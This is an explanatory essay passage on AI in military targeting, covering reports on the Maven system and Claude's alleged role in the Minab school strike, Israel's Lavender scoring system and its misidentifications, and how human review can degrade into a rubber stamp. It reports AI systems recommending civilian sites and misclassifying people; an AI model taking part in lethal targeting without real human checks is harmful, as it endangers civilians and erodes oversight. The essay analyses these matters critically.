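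People may have come to credit Claude, the most famous part of the Maven system, with a figure that was reported for the whole system. Common Dreams, citing the *Washington Post*, says that Maven, "which contains" Claude, helped select 1,000 targets. A reader who knows Claude but has never heard of Maven can easily remember this as Claude choosing 1,000 targets. Defense One objects to a similar simplification by a Pentagon programmer, who called the whole thing "a Claude-based system".

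The denial isn't strong evidence either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company has no access to information about how the military used its models, so someone close to Anthropic may not know. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* describes Claude expressing regret about helping to select targets in Iran while confusing which targets they were. Those statements are no better evidence than the admissions Robby Starbuck got from Google's AI, and regret is a likely reply to a question that implies guilt.

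### Accounts of AI's role at Minab

Within days, a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) on 8 March asked whether Claude, "if, in fact, used here", had mistaken the school for part of the naval base. On 11 March, the *Washington Post* reported that the school had been on a US target list, and the *New York Times* reported that a preliminary military inquiry pointed to outdated data.

On 18 March, Albergotti reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the humans who compile the target lists. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than people and might have found the school online. That argument applies to a system told to search online, but a system that reads only the target database would repeat any errors in it.

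In June, Amodei said he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. He also said he thought the strike had followed Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web points out that these statements are hard to reconcile. If he did not know how Claude was used, he could not know whether a human had made the final decision.

The most detailed account came in September, when Bloomberg described the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry after speaking to people involved in it. According to Chennamkulath and EconoTimes, these people blamed outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, a compressed timetable and too much reliance on AI. They said Maven had included the site in its recommendations for the first day of the war, and that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had trusted the recommendations too much. Work on target lists that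 had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

Both this account and the March one trace the false classification to people and an old database, so they conflict less than they seem to. Bloomberg's sources added that software then proposed the site and that staff trusted it. If they are right, Albergotti was too quick to conclude that the early suspicion of AI "turned out to be wrong", although that suspicion was wrong about where the error began. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the evidence than Albergotti's, but they were also anonymous, and officials under investigation may want to shift some of the blame to software.

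None of these accounts connects a language model to this target. Bloomberg's sources said Maven recommended the site, but Maven has many parts, and ranking entries from a database doesn't require a language model. Claude may have summarised documents about Minab or never processed anything about the place.

It is also uncertain whether the strike would have happened without Maven. People had built the list that included the site, and the Belgrade embassy bombing shows that a slower process can lead to the same mistake. But Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With fewer targets, planners might have left this one for later or looked at it more closely.

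By 23 October the Pentagon had not published its findings or said when it would. Congressman Jason Crow had asked for a date by 26 October, while Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. David Petraeus, a retired general, said on 23 October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting and that a person had made the decision. EconoTimes notes that this was his assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

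### Lavender and people with the same name

Parsi compared the bombing of Tehran with Israel's war in Gaza, where the best-known reports of AI targeting concern a system called Lavender. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. As they described it, Lavender classifies people and is not a language model. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, using signs such as being in a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. Early in the war, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

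According to the officers, a check of several hundred people Lavender had marked found that about 90 per cent were connected with Hamas. The army then approved wide use of Lavender's lists. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on them, about 3,700 were listed by mistake.

The 10 per cent here is a share of the people the system marked. A system could also be called "90 per cent accurate" if it correctly marked 90 per cent of militants and wrongly marked 10 per cent of all civilians. In a population of a million adults, 30,000 of them militants, that system would mark 27,000 militants and 97,000 civilians, so nearly four in five of the people on its list would be civilians.

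The officers said that Lavender sometimes mistakenly marked residents who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. The name errors are the same kind of entity conflation that allegedly attributed another man's life sentence to James Keene, but here attributing a militant's details to a civilian could lead to the civilian's death. The phone errors are closer to the Minab case, because the link between the phone number and the militant had once been correct.

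The definition of a militant also caused errors. One source told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers, so the system learned to treat people with similar communication patterns as members of Hamas. More accurate software would only have reproduced the mistaken labels more faithfully.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said that the system in question is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts have to examine each target independently. The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk, later reported by *The Guardian*, in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find members of Hamas. But the talk doesn't confirm the error rate or how the army used the lists.

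Common Dreams quotes the journalist Jacob Ward as claiming that "those same systems" were now running over Iran. This is possible, but no public evidence ties Lavender to Police Park, and Lavender scores people, so it would be an odd choice for finding police stations. If AI was involved at all, a better candidate would be Habsora, another Israeli system, which proposes buildings and other places to bomb.

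### What a human check can catch

Officers told Abraham that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. This check would catch some mistakes, such as a woman using a militant's phone, but would miss a man with the same name as a militant.

The US average was almost as fast, at a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That pace doesn't prove that careful review was impossible, because many people work at once and staff had prepared many of the targets long in advance. An hour of fresh checking for each target would have taken 1,000 hours of work, or 125 people for one eight-hour shift, which a force of that size could surely have managed.

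A bigger weakness is that several checks can depend on the same evidence. If three reviewers each miss one error in five and work from different sources, all three will miss the same error only once in 125 cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all consult the same outdated record, the second and third reviews add almost nothing. The Minab building passed repeated reviews in this way. A recommendation from Maven may have seemed like further confirmation, but it added no new evidence about the building's classification if Maven took that classification from the same database.

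US procedure includes an optional step, target vetting, to check whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started it for Minab. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a profession during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people for the work.

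Critics of military AI expect the problem to get worse. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports this warning from a September hearing in Washington. The Next Web reports that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risks, similarly warned that human decisions could become little more than a "rubber stamp". Albergotti is more hopeful and compares military AI with self-driving cars, which can have terrible accidents and still be safer than human drivers. But companies can count a car's crashes per mile, and no such record exists for air strikes because outsiders seldom learn what a bomb was meant to hit. Craig Jones, who researches military targeting at Newcastle University, told *Nature* that there is no evidence that AI reduces civilian deaths or wrongful targeting decisions.

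The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command has responded by tightening its procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence. This could help if the new checks use evidence from outside the target database. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Such a check might well have flagged the Minab school. It would presumably also flag a target called Police Park as a park, but it could not show whether a police unit had moved in the night before.
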